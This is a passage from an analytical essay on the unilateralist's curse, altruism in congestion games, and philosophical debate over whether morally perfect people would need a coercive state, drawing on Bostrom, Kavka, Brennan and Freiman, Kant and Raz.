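| Number of agents | Harmful act happens if any one can act | Harmful act happens if a majority must agree |
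|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 99% | practically 0% |

Each agent is right 95 per cent of the time, and none is selfish or biased towards acting. But a group of a hundred is almost certain to do harm if any member can act alone. In a group of ten, requiring at least six votes in favour before acting cuts the chance of harm from 40 per cent to about 3 in a million.

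Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and pay too much. They also relate it to Condorcet's jury theorem. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to be too high, and its error grows with the number of people estimating.

Giving everyone a veto only reverses the problem. If an act would be good and each of ten agents has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one will block it about 40 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can block a resolution, while accepting that some vetoes reflect national interests.

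The benefit of voting depends on the agents making different mistakes. Suppose a misleading report fools all ten agents 4 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time each has an independent 1 per cent chance of error. Each agent is still wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

| How ten agents' errors are related | Any one can act | Majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.0003% |
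| Mostly shared | 13% | 4% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

Shared errors make it less dangerous to let any agent act alone, because ten agents who always agree are no more likely to err than one. But they also remove nearly all the protection a vote provides. A vote among the mostly similar agents is more than ten thousand times as likely to approve a harmful act as a vote among the independent ones. AI agents built on the same model may be closer to the bottom row than the top.

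Requiring a majority can also block an act that would have done good. If each of ten agents recognises a good act 95 per cent of the time, they will fail to reach a majority only about 6 times in 100,000. But if the benefit is hard to see and each agent has only a 40 per cent chance of recognising it, six will agree only about 17 per cent of the time, whereas the act is almost certain to happen if any agent can act alone.

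Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have benefited humanity overall, and a forum post called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Their answer to the objection is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a push towards acting alone. That seems right as far as it goes, and it means that the case for a vote is weaker wherever people are already afraid to go against the group.

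An agent can also correct for the problem without consulting anyone, by asking what the act is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, since her decision matters only in that case. In one of the paper's models, an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and a lone agent should proceed if her estimate of its value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1, the typical size of an error, with four. Another forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that people wrongly assume the curse affects all kinds of agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents would escape it, but doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

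Simpler rules need less calculation. If everyone leaves the decision to the tallest person, the chance of a harmful act among our ten agents falls from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt that rule, but a law or custom that gives the decision to one body can work the same way. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", so a scientist may keep believing that her colleagues are wrong as long as she doesn't publish. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and they kept to the moratorium until they met at Asilomar the following February.

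These rules depend on well-meaning people standing aside even when they feel sure they are right. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each cool the planet. Four agree to be bound by a vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. If one of our ten agents behaved like that fifth nation, the chance of the harmful act would return to about 5 per cent. This is much lower than 40 per cent, but it may be too high if the harm would be catastrophic.

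### When altruists share the roads

Computer scientists have studied whether altruism helps people who share roads, networks or other facilities. They often use the price of anarchy to measure the harm done by uncoordinated choices. For a single game, this is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means uncoordinated choices do no harm. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the highest value for any game in the class.

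In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) give each player a level of altruism α, the weight she puts on other players' costs, like the neighbours' *w*. In a linear congestion game, each player chooses a set of roads, and each additional person on a road increases its delay by the same amount. Caragiannis and co-authors had shown that the price of anarchy in these games is at most (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), and Chen and colleagues confirm with a simple example that some games reach this limit. The limit rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for complete altruists.

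With α set to 1, that example has three drivers, three main roads and three lanes. A main road takes each driver 2 minutes for every car on it, and a lane takes 1 minute for every car on it. Each driver's short route is one main road and one lane, neither of which is on anyone else's short route. Her long route is the other two main roads and one of the other lanes.

| Routes | Minutes for each driver | Total |
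|---|---|---|
| All take the short route | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
| All take the long route | 9, 9, 9 | 27 |
| One switches from long to short | 8, 9, 10 | 27 |

Suppose all three drivers are taking the long route. A selfish driver would switch to the short route because it would save her a minute. The short route is quicker for her whatever the others do, so three selfish drivers all take it and end up with the lowest possible total travel time. An altruistic driver has no reason to switch, because her switch would add a minute to another driver's trip and leave the total at 27. If the main roads were slightly faster, switching alone would increase the total, and she would have a reason to stay.

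Altruism can do even more damage when people share a fixed bill. Suppose ten households can choose between two boilers, one costing £1 a day to run and the other £20, and each boiler's users split its cost equally. All ten are using the expensive one, at £2 each. A selfish household would switch and pay £1, but its neighbours would still run the old boiler, so the total would rise from £20 to £21. A household with an α of one half is indifferent between the two and may stay. A completely altruistic household would refuse to switch alone however much the old boiler cost, so there is no limit to how bad the equilibrium can be.

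The table gives the price of anarchy for the classes of game that Chen and colleagues discuss. In a utility game, players choose which resources to provide, and each additional resource benefits society less the more there already are.

| Class of game | Selfish (α = 0) | Halfway (α = 0.5) | Altruistic (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Sharing a bill among *n* players | *n* | 2*n* | no limit |
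| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, each player picks one road from the same list | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In the last row, altruism eliminates the loss as long as no player chooses a road at random. If players do randomise, the price of anarchy is at least 2, however altruistic they are.

Altruism also tends to help when there are so many drivers that none of them makes a noticeable difference alone. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) reports that in Chen and Kempe's study of such traffic, the price of anarchy falls as altruism rises. But Hill and Brown find in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) that a mixture of altruists and selfish drivers can cause more congestion on some networks than selfish drivers alone. They find that altruists are sure to help on series-parallel networks, which consist of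 roads joined end to end or side by side.

The figures 2.5 and 3 each describe the worst equilibrium on the worst network in the class, so the increase does not mean that kinder drivers would make a typical city's traffic 20 per cent worse. The worst network for altruists may be one where selfish drivers do very well, as in the example. The price of anarchy also doesn't measure how often people reach the worst equilibrium. Altruism improves the limit for the best equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show that in linear congestion games, the total travel time in that equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible, so the limit falls from 2 for selfish drivers (α = 0) to 1 for complete altruists (α = 1).

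The three altruistic drivers could therefore do as well as selfish ones if they spoke for a minute before setting off. They would all agree to take the short routes, and none would then want to change. The ten households could likewise agree to move to the cheap boiler on the same day.

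## Would morally perfect people need a coercive state?

The ten households only have to agree on a day to switch boilers and then trust one another to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether morally perfect people could run a whole society this way. Ideal statists think even such people would need a state, and ideal anarchists think they would not. In *Why not anarchism?*, a 2022 article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman defend ideal anarchism. They count the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen as an ally, and John Rawls and Gregory Kavka among their opponents.

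Nobody in the imagined society steals, so it doesn't need police to catch thieves, but it still has conflicts. David Estlund (2017) points out in *Prime Justice* that two neighbours can both want most of the water in a stream without either having any vice. Ideal statists have to show that good people would sometimes need force to deal with such conflicts or some other difficulty. Rawls thought they would need it to be sure that everyone was contributing, while Kavka thought they would need it because they would disagree about what was right.

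### Would good people trust one another to contribute?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues that people with a sense of justice want to do their share in a fair scheme as long as enough others do theirs. Even if they all know that they share this sense of justice, they may not fully trust one another. As in the stag hunt, someone who suspects that others are holding back may hold back too. A public rule with penalties removes the grounds for suspicion, so Rawls thought that even a just society would need a coercive government, although its penalties could be mild and it might never have to impose them.

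In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok separates this problem from free-riding. In his example, a river is rising and a town needs a dike six feet high, because a lower one would be useless. The table gives one resident's payoffs.

| | Too few others help | Enough others help |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −100 | 900 |
| She stays at home | 0 | 950 |

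If enough others help, a resident gains 50 by staying at home and free-riding. If too few help, she has nobody to free-ride on and stays at home only because her work would achieve nothing. Tabarrok then imagines residents who would never knowingly free-ride but do not know this about one another. Each would help if she expected the others to, but if they all expect one another to stay at home, nobody helps and the town floods.

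The mayor can help without threatening anyone. He asks everyone who is willing to work to come to the town hall, and promises to start only if enough people turn up, so nobody risks working for nothing. This is an assurance contract. Many crowdfunding sites use the same principle when they return backers' money if a project misses its target. But walking to the town hall takes a little effort, so the meeting may fail just because people expect it to and stay home.

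Tabarrok's solution is a dominant assurance contract, which pays people for signing if too few others sign. He gives an example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). Ten people would each get $100 of benefit from something that costs $800. An entrepreneur offers to provide it if all ten agree to pay $80 each. If anyone refuses, he pays $5 to each person who signed. Someone who expects another person to refuse should sign to collect the $5, and someone who expects the other nine to sign should also sign, because she gains $20 by signing and nothing by refusing. Signing is therefore her dominant choice, meaning that it is better for her whatever the others do.

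Brennan and Freiman use a contract of this kind to answer Rawls. Each person pledges $100 to a project that goes ahead if the pledges reach $100,000, so it needs 1,000 pledges. If they fall short, everyone who pledged gets a $10 bonus. Suppose a town has 1,500 residents, and the project would be worth $150 to each of them whether or not she paid.

| Number of others who pledge | Her gain if she pledges | Her gain if she does not |
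|---|---|---|
| 998 or fewer | $10 | $0 |
| Exactly 999 | $50 | $0 |
| 1,000 or more | $50 | $150 |

Pledging is not dominant, because a resident does better to keep her money if the project can go ahead without it. It was dominant in the example with ten people only because the contract needed all of them. Tabarrok shows that if a contract needs fewer than everyone, it is not an equilibrium for everyone to sign. In this town, the equilibria without randomising are those in which exactly 1,000 residents pay and 500 do not. The project still goes ahead, but the contract doesn't determine who pays. The organiser could make pledging dominant again by requiring all 1,500 pledges, but then one forgetful resident could stop the project. If the project were a bridge, he could instead keep non-payers off it, which would reduce the $150 in the table to zero and make pledging dominant.

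The flaw matters much less for perfect people. A resident who refuses to free-ride will pledge even if she expects 1,000 others to, and the bonus gives her a reason to pledge if she expects the project to fail. So she has a reason to pledge in all three rows. If everyone is like her, the organiser collects $150,000 and can return a third of it.

These contracts have helped ordinary people too. Tabarrok reports in Cato Unbound that a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that people provided more public goods when they used them. But the contracts work less well when the organiser doesn't know how much people value the good. In one of Tabarrok's models, each person's benefit is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only she knows it. With a large group, the most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to provide. The LessWrong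 post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives similar reasons to doubt that the contracts could raise much money under realistic conditions. Morally perfect people would answer honestly if an organiser asked what the project was worth to them, though some might be mistaken.

Rawls seems right that good people would need assurance, but they could often get it without force. For instance, they might hire an auditor to publish how much money had come in. *Domination and enforcement* notes that people who follow a rule only if others do can all follow it voluntarily if something other than force assures them that the others will comply. Moreover, penalties reassure people only if they trust officials to impose them, and in a society of perfect people the officials are no more trustworthy than anyone else.

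A contract needs a proposal that people can sign. In a passage that Tabarrok quotes in Cato Unbound, David Hume argued that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people can hardly agree on so complicated a plan, and each will look for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the others. Morally perfect people would not look for excuses, but they might still disagree about the plan. Kavka's argument starts from this kind of disagreement.

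### Why might good people fight?

Kavka argues in five steps:

1. Morally perfect people can disagree, through no fault of their own, about what is right.
2. Some of them will care more about other moral values than about reaching a compromise.
3. Those who refuse to compromise will tend to get their way, so their attitude will spread.
4. Ostracism and other informal punishments will not reliably stop it from spreading.
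5. Morally perfect people therefore need a government that can enforce its decisions.

It is hard to deny that blameless people can disagree. Kavka says they may differ about the scope of a moral principle, the meaning of a moral term, or how a principle applies to a particular case. They might agree, for example, that killing the innocent is wrong but disagree about whether this includes killing pigs. He compares his view with what Rawls later called the burdens of judgment, the reasons sincere and reasonable people reach different conclusions. For instance, evidence can be complicated, and people's experience affects how they weigh it.

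Disagreement would do little harm if everyone preferred giving way to quarrelling. Kavka mentions the comic-strip character Caspar Milquetoast, whose main goal is to avoid a quarrel. People like him would not need a state to keep the peace. But a morally perfect person may care about other things more than avoiding quarrels. Someone who believes that killing a pig is as bad as killing a child is unlikely to accept a compromise in which a farmer slaughters ten pigs instead of twenty. Her refusal is not selfish, and it is admirable if she is right about pigs.

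In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, Brennan sets out what Kavka must assume. It must be permissible for morally perfect people to fight over their disagreements, and they must have no duty to adopt a peaceful way of settling them. Other people must be entitled to stop such a fight even though it is assumed not to be unjust, and creating a state must be the best way for them to stop it.

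Brennan accepts that all of this could be true in bizarre circumstances. He imagines a comic-book villain who makes 95 per cent of people believe that everyone else is a mass murderer whom they must kill at once. The deceived people are blameless because they cannot help believing it, and the other 5 per cent can stop the killing only by organising a state. Brennan thinks that under normal circumstances perfect people would recognise one another as perfect and settle their differences peacefully. But nobody has deceived the woman who wants to save the pigs. She may know that the farmer is a good man who honestly disagrees with her and still think she ought to stop him.

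### Would uncompromising people take over?

Kavka supports his claim that stubbornness would spread with an argument adapted from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Stubbornness could spread without being inherited, because new members of a society may copy those who succeed, or successful people may gain control of the resources used to educate the young. He adds that there is more than one way to be morally perfect, so a newcomer does nothing wrong by choosing the more successful way.

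A simple model helps to test this. Two people dispute something worth 1. If both are compromisers, they get ½ each. An uncompromiser who meets a compromiser takes it all. Two uncompromisers get *d* each, where *d* is zero if they end up with nothing and negative if they hurt each other.

Let *u* be the proportion of uncompromisers, and suppose people meet at random. A compromiser gets (1 − *u*)/2 on average, and an uncompromiser gets (1 − *u*) + *ud*. The uncompromiser's advantage is therefore (1 − *u*)/2 + *ud*. If *d* is zero or more, this is positive as long as any compromisers are left, so uncompromisers take over. If *d* is negative, they spread only until *u* reaches 1/(1 − 2*d*), where their advantage disappears.

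| Result when two uncompromisers meet (*d*) | Final share of uncompromisers | Disputes between two uncompromisers | Average result per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| −0.1 | 83% | 69% | 0.08 |
| −1 | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |
| −9.5 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.48 |

So uncompromisers take over completely only if their quarrels are harmless to them. If *d* is zero, nobody gets hurt, but the stream's water goes to waste because neither neighbour will let the other have any. When conflict is harmful enough to be frightening, uncompromisers remain a minority.

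This weakens Kavka's claim about a takeover, but it doesn't remove his case for government. With *d* at −1, one dispute in nine is between two uncompromisers, and people get a third of a unit on average, rather than the half they would get if everyone compromised. A state that made everyone compromise would be worth having if its burden on each person were less than a sixth of a unit per dispute. Kavka thinks government would probably be less of a burden among angels than among ordinary people, so it isn't obvious to him which group would have the stronger case for it overall.

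The model also assumes, as Kavka says, that the way a person handles disputes doesn't affect how many she has or with whom. In reality, people might avoid someone who never gives way. If an uncompromiser among compromisers has fewer than half as many dealings as everyone else, she will end up with less than they do.

It is also unclear why a morally perfect person would copy whoever gets the most. If she compromises because she thinks it is right, she has no obvious reason to stop when others gain by refusing. Kavka's claim is more convincing when refusing would bring a moral gain. If she keeps giving way about where to build a clinic and comes to believe that people are dying as a result, she has a moral reason to be less accommodating.

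### Could they keep the peace by shunning people?

Kavka considers two kinds of people who might restrain uncompromisers. Avengers compromise with strangers but refuse to compromise with anyone who has refused them before. Suppose each pair of neighbours has five disputes and *d* is 0.1. In a town of avengers, an uncompromiser gets 1 from her first dispute with a neighbour and 0.1 from each of the other four, a total of 1.4. Two avengers get 2.5 each from their five disputes, so refusing to compromise leaves her worse off.

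But a town of uncompromisers is stable too. A lone avenger there gets nothing from her first dispute with a neighbour and 0.1 from each of the rest, for a total of 0.4. Two uncompromisers would get 0.5 each. Kavka notes that such a society might switch between the two states over the very long run. And if people have only one dispute with each neighbour, an avenger never gets a chance to retaliate.

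Guardians shun anyone who has wrongly refused to compromise, even with someone else. Kavka compares them to the conscientious inhabitants of John Locke's state of nature, who have a right to punish wrongs done to others. An uncompromiser then has to worry about her reputation with people she has never met. Kavka cites a formal study of such third-party punishment by Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee, but they acknowledge that their result requires quite restrictive assumptions.

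Guardians may also disagree about whom to shun, since some will think the woman defending the pigs is a heroine. Or they may have the facts wrong. Bleeding Heart Libertarians quotes an example from Estlund's book *Democratic Authority* about a stateless society called Prejuria. At least a dozen people say they saw a shopkeeper, Ms. Powers, sneaking out of a rival's shop just before it burned down. For the next year, nobody will talk to her, trade with her, or step in when people attack her.

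Brennan objects that the people of Prejuria are plainly not good people. He says a society without termites needs no exterminators. His objection holds for the attacks, because good people would not make them. But a dozen honest witnesses can be mistaken, and kind people who believed them might still stop buying from Ms. Powers, so she would need a fair hearing. A state could provide one, but so could anyone whose judgement the others trusted.

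### Would they obey an arbitrator?

Brennan and Freiman propose that perfect people could take their disputes to private arbitrators. Real communities have run private courts, though their members were not perfect. Kavka had already replied that if obeying the arbitrator is voluntary, people who value something above agreement or keeping promises will either refuse to promise obedience or break the promise when enough is at stake. If someone forces them to obey, he argued, "there is what amounts to a government."

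The second part of this reply is insufficiently argued. Kavka himself does not normally count street gangs as governments, although they use force. Several arbitration firms, each enforcing decisions against its own customers, would use force without any one firm having a monopoly on it. They might fight one another or merge into something very like a state, but Kavka would need a further argument to show that they must.

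The first part is more convincing, but it also applies to the state. The woman who would defy an arbitrator to save the pigs has just as much reason to defy a court. The state can stop her only by overpowering her or by making resistance look hopeless. Kavka admits that resistance may not always look hopeless, since people may not know how much force the government has. So some disputes would still end in violence under a state, though probably fewer than without one.

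Brennan and Freiman also argue that uncompromising people would capture the state. If, as Kavka assumes, refusing to compromise helps people get their way, it should also help them get into office, and whoever controls the state can win many disputes at once. Suppose a third of the population is uncompromising, as in the model with *d* at −1, and two people chosen at random both want an office. If compromisers always give way to uncompromisers, an uncompromiser will take the office whenever at least one of the two is uncompromising, which happens five times out of nine.

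Higgs made a similar argument about vicious people, and in both cases it matters how the state fills its offices. Most people in this example are compromisers, and they could vote against candidates who never give way. A constitution could also divide power, as Madison wanted. Madison thought angelic rulers would need no such controls, but Kavka disagreed and planned to argue the point in a book, *Governing Angels*. The danger of capture is a reason for perfect people to design their state carefully, but it is a reason to do without one only if the captured state would be worse than the disputes it was meant to settle.

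### Blameless, or never mistaken?

Kavka's angels are blameless but can be wrong. A perfect person could instead be one who is never wrong about morality, the facts or other people. Much of the dispute depends on which meaning is used, and there is also a position in between.

| What everyone has | Could they doubt one another? | Could they disagree about what is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Good motives | Yes | Yes |
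| Good motives, and knowledge that everyone else has them | Yes, since others may err or lose confidence | Yes |
| Good motives and no mistakes of any kind | Hardly | Only if morality allows more than one answer |

Rawls and Kavka both describe people who can lack confidence or make mistakes. Brennan replies that perfect people would recognise one another as perfect, which assumes that they know more. That knowledge would prevent most or all of the suspicion that Rawls feared, but to end the argument about the pigs, at least one side would still have to know more about ethics.

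People who never made mistakes would still need some shared rules. Estlund suggests that there may be several combinations of property rules and moral norms, each flawless if everyone follows it. Infallible people would have to settle on one, as drivers have to settle on a side of the road. Once they had, it is hard to see why anyone would need to threaten them into following it.

Whether blameless but fallible people need a coercive state depends mainly on whether morality requires them to accept the result of a fair procedure when they think it is wrong. If morality always requires this, a person who defies the arbitrator is not morally perfect, and Kavka's uncompromisers do not belong in the society he describes. If it sometimes doesn't, blameless people may fight each other.

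A duty to accept the result seems plausible for most disputes. Someone who would rather have the town's only bridge further upstream should put up with losing. The duty is much less plausible when she believes the result will kill innocent people. Kavka therefore has a good case that force is needed in the gravest disputes, but not in ordinary ones. Even then, the state might keep the peace by making the person who was right give way.

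### What if both kinds of society would work?

Brennan and Freiman also argue that a society without coercion would be better in itself. They take their example from G. A. Cohen, who used a camping trip to argue for socialism in *Why Not Socialism?* (2009). Cohen's campers share their equipment and divide the chores so that everyone can have a good time. He thought most people would prefer this to a trip on which the best angler demanded better fish and the owners of the pans charged rent.

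Brennan and Freiman use a camping trip to compare voluntary cooperation with the coerced kind. Suppose the campers on one trip wash the dishes because doing so is fair. On another trip, the same people wash the same dishes, but a warden has threatened to fine anyone who doesn't. The dishes are just as clean, but most people would probably rather go on the first trip.

This preference supports Brennan and Freiman's tie-breaker. They hold that there is a presumption against coercion, so perfect people should do without a state if they would do equally well either way. The argument is reasonable, but it applies only when there is a tie. When fights are damaging in the model above, people without a state lose a third of what they could have had, and a mild presumption might not outweigh that loss. The presumption would be especially weak against a state like the one Rawls imagined, which threatens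 penalties but may never have to impose them.

The camping trip can't show a tie either, because the campers are few, they like one another, and anyone who is unhappy can go home. Brennan and Freiman claim that large societies of perfect people could also manage without a state, but that claim has to rest on the contracts and the arbitrators.

In *The moral benefits of coercion*, Chahboun (2024) argues that coercive institutions would be morally beneficial even among morally perfect people, for two reasons unrelated to making them comply.

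One benefit of a state is that people need less willpower to do what is right. Under anarchism, they have to keep choosing to do it. For example, a woman who pays a voluntary contribution every month has to decide each time not to spend the money on her children. She always decides correctly, since she is morally perfect, but it may still be a strain. If the state takes the money from her wages, she has nothing to decide. She could get most of this benefit by arranging an automatic payment with her bank, though she would still need some willpower not to cancel it when money was short.

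Chahboun's other reason is that a state counters the domination that results from differences in natural endowments. Suppose a farmer is much stronger than his neighbour and could take her crops whenever he liked. He never will, but she still depends on his good character. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, one person dominates another to the extent that he has a power, which she does not control, to interfere in her choices. On this view, the farmer dominates his neighbour even though he leaves her alone. Kant also thought freedom required a state, though his idea of freedom was slightly different.

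*Domination and enforcement* argues against Pettit that a state cannot solve this problem. To improve on an ideal stateless society, the state would have to give the neighbour a kind of control that did not depend on potential dominators' willingness to go along with it. But if police officers protect her from the farmer, for example, she still depends on the officers to keep protecting her and not to take the crops themselves.

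A defender of Chahboun could answer that it is better to depend on many people who check one another than on a single strong neighbour. That is true of ordinary people, because a conspiracy of officials is less likely than one farmer losing his temper. But among perfect people neither will happen, so the difference is harder to see. If the mere possibility of interference is objectionable, the officials' power to interfere is objectionable too.

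### What would follow for imperfect people?

Estlund uses the case of Professor Procrastinate to explain how standards for perfect people relate to standards for everyone else. A journal has asked the professor to review a book. He ought to accept and write the review, and he is able to do both. But if he accepts, he will never write it, so perhaps he ought to decline.

Estlund calls the requirement to decline concessive because it assumes that the professor will do something wrong. If he were going to write the review, he would have no reason to decline. The requirement to accept and write is non-concessive, and it applies even if he never writes the review. Estlund concludes that the non-concessive requirement is more fundamental, although the concessive one may be more urgent.

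A requirement to have police because some people steal is also concessive. Ideal statists claim that people ought to have a state even if nobody does anything wrong, and ideal anarchists deny it. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick doubted that answers to questions like this would be useful in actual conditions. Estlund replies that the question might still have a true answer, and that people who drop their keys in the dark should not search elsewhere just because the light is better there.

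But Sidgwick's doubt is a good reason not to draw practical conclusions too quickly. Even if Brennan and Freiman are right about perfect people, a government that closed its police stations for that reason would be relying on what people ought to do without considering what they will do. An editor would make the same mistake by sending Procrastinate the book because he ought to review it, without considering whether he will.

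## What does law provide besides the threat of punishment?

Besides police, a legal system provides courts, a land registry and written statutes. Good people might need these even if they had no use for the police.

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke listed three things that people lack without government: a settled and known law, an impartial judge with authority to apply it, and the power to carry out a just decision. Only the last involves force. Locke thought that people without government already had rights, including the right to punish anyone who violated them, but he objected that each person had to judge his own case. People favour themselves and their friends, so they punish their enemies too harshly and care too little about wrongs done to strangers.

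Locke's objection to people judging their own cases matters less the better people are. Good people would not be vengeful, though they might still favor their own side without noticing, as Madison warned. If they were perfectly impartial and well informed, Locke would have little reason to object. Immanuel Kant thought even these people would need a judge.

### Why Kant thought good people needed institutions

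Kant argued in the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), that people need public institutions "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be." Arthur Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains this need through Kant's idea of freedom as not being subject to another person's choice. Without public institutions, nobody is obliged to defer to what other people do, claim or judge, because deferring would mean being subject to their choices. Ripstein identifies three defects in a society without such institutions and matches each with a branch of government that remedies it.

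| Defect | Example | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral choice: nobody can create new duties for others by her own decision | A woman fences off an unowned field and tells everyone to keep out | A legislature that authorises people to acquire property |
| Assurance: nobody has to respect others' property unless they will respect hers | Her neighbour has no guarantee that she will keep off his land if he keeps off hers | An executive that enforces everyone's rights |
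| Indeterminacy: general rules do not settle how they apply to particular cases | They agree that she owns the field but disagree about where it ends | A judiciary that decides disputes |

The problem with the fence is that the woman, on her own, gives everyone else a new duty to keep out of the field, even when she is away for a month. If she only stood in the field, nobody else could stand in the same spot, but they already had a duty not to push her. The philosopher A. John Simmons objected that people often impose new duties on others without any harm, as when they take over a public tennis court, register a patent, or buy a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein replies that tennis courts and patent offices already depend on public rules, and that buying the stamp gives nobody a new duty, since others already had to leave it alone when it belonged to someone else.

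Kant thought that everyone has to authorise a rule allowing people to claim fields, and that they can do so only through a legislature that acts for all of them. Showing that the rule benefits everybody would not be enough, because he thought nobody may force others into an arrangement just because it is good for them.

The assurance defect resembles the stag hunt, but Kant's argument is about what people owe one another and doesn't depend on predicting that anyone will cheat. If the neighbour keeps off the woman's field while she remains free to use his, he lets his property serve her purposes. Kant accepts that some people are willing to do this, but in his view nobody has a duty to do it or to assume that others are willing.

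An executive provides assurance mainly by guaranteeing a remedy. If somebody takes your pen, it is still your pen, and making him return it or pay for it only gives you back what you already had. Ripstein treats deterrence as secondary. A threat cannot deter a miner who follows a coal seam under his neighbour's land by mistake, because he doesn't know that he is trespassing. His neighbour still gets compensation for the coal. So a rule about remedies is useful even among people who never do wrong on purpose.

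Well-intentioned people would find indeterminacy the hardest defect to avoid. A rule cannot settle its own application, since a second rule about how to apply it would need a third, and so on without end. The neighbours may both be honest and calm and still disagree by ten metres about where the boundary lies. Either could give way to keep the peace, but neither has a duty to accept the other's opinion. More dangerously, two people may each sincerely believe that the other is attacking, and each use force only in self-defence. A court can later find that one of them was mistaken. The court may also be wrong, but its decision is final because it has authority to decide for everyone.

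Locke wanted a judge to correct for partiality. Kant's reason for wanting one would apply to impartial neighbours too, and it is convincing even to someone who doesn't share his idea of freedom, because the boundary between the neighbours has to be somewhere. It is less clear that the judge must be a public official. Ripstein says that members of a voluntary association may well accept its rules and its ways of settling disputes, but that nobody is entitled to hold them to these if their purposes change. That matters for what people are bound to do, but for cooperation it may be enough that they keep accepting the decisions.

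### Is force part of having a right?

Kant's legislature, judiciary and executive correspond roughly to the claims that people need shared rules, an authority to settle disputes, and force. He didn't think anyone could have the first two without force. He held that a right is an entitlement to coerce, so a right to a field includes being entitled to have trespassers removed. Without a public body to enforce it, the right is only provisional, even if everybody behaves well. Kant concluded that people who cannot avoid dealing with one another may even force each other to join a common state.

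Kant had earlier taught something much closer to Madison's view. In his 1784 lectures on natural right, he told his students that civil society would be unnecessary if everyone had the same insight into right and the same good will. Ripstein quotes this in a footnote and denies that it was Kant's considered position. Even in the lectures, Kant required more than good will, because people with the same insight into right would agree about the boundary, or at least about the principles for drawing it.

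*Domination and enforcement* reads the main argument of Kant's *Doctrine of Right* as supporting a system of rules made on everyone's behalf. Kant joined this to the case for a single body with the exclusive right to enforce the rules, but on this reading that case is a further argument, which one can reject. A society could in principle have an elaborate legal system, including procedures for changing its rules and applying them to cases, that everybody followed voluntarily.

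The philosopher Robert Hanna reads Kant as an anarchist. He argues that Kant's official political theory contradicts his ethics, and that Kant's real view, found in his book on religion, is that people should leave the state behind and form a worldwide ethical community. Baxley (2017) disagrees in *Why Even Kantian Angels Need the State*. She argues that even if everyone always did their duty, each person's freedom would depend on the good will of others, and only enforceable rights could guarantee that freedom.

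This reply has the same weakness as the republican argument about the strong farmer. Officials provide the guarantee, so in a society of angels it depends on their good will too. Baxley makes a better argument elsewhere in her paper. Kant held that nobody can be certain that anyone, including herself, has ever acted purely from duty. If he was right, angels could not be sure that they were angels, and they might reasonably want protection in case they were not. But that would be protection against bad will, and the boundary dispute would arise even if everyone had good will.

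### Would angels have law?

Legal philosophers have used angels to ask whether a system without threats could still be law. In the best-known example, from *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz imagined rational beings who have more than enough reason to obey the law regardless of sanctions. Lukina explains in *Angels, Demons, Us* (2026) that these angels pursue their own interests when they think it right to do so, and that they can be mistaken.

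Raz thought angels would still have most of the institutions of a human legal system. They would disagree about values and policies, so they would need a legislature, and courts to interpret its rules and choose between solutions where the rules allowed more than one. They would also need rules about compensation, since an angel who misread the facts might damage someone else's property.

Raz's account of authority explains why an angel might follow a rule instead of her own judgement. He argued that an authority is justified when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by deciding for themselves. For example, someone who stores dangerous chemicals wants to avoid poisoning her neighbours, and she will probably manage this better by following regulations written by chemists. Lukina adds, drawing on the legal theorist Larry Alexander, that even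 if angels could reach the right decision by talking for long enough, the time they spent might be worth more than the improvement in the decision.

Tamanaha (2021), in *Societies of Angels and Non-Coercive Legal Systems*, objects that morally perfect angels would always do what was right, so no disputes would arise and courts would have nothing to do. This is a good objection to some versions of the example, but Raz allowed his angels to be wrong. Lukina finds a reply for infallible angels in Thomas Aquinas, who thought that angels never erred about matters within their natural knowledge, but that higher angels understood more at once and therefore guided the lower. That guidance seems closer to teaching than to law, because if angels differ only in how much they know, the better informed can explain things to the rest without anyone having to settle a dispute.

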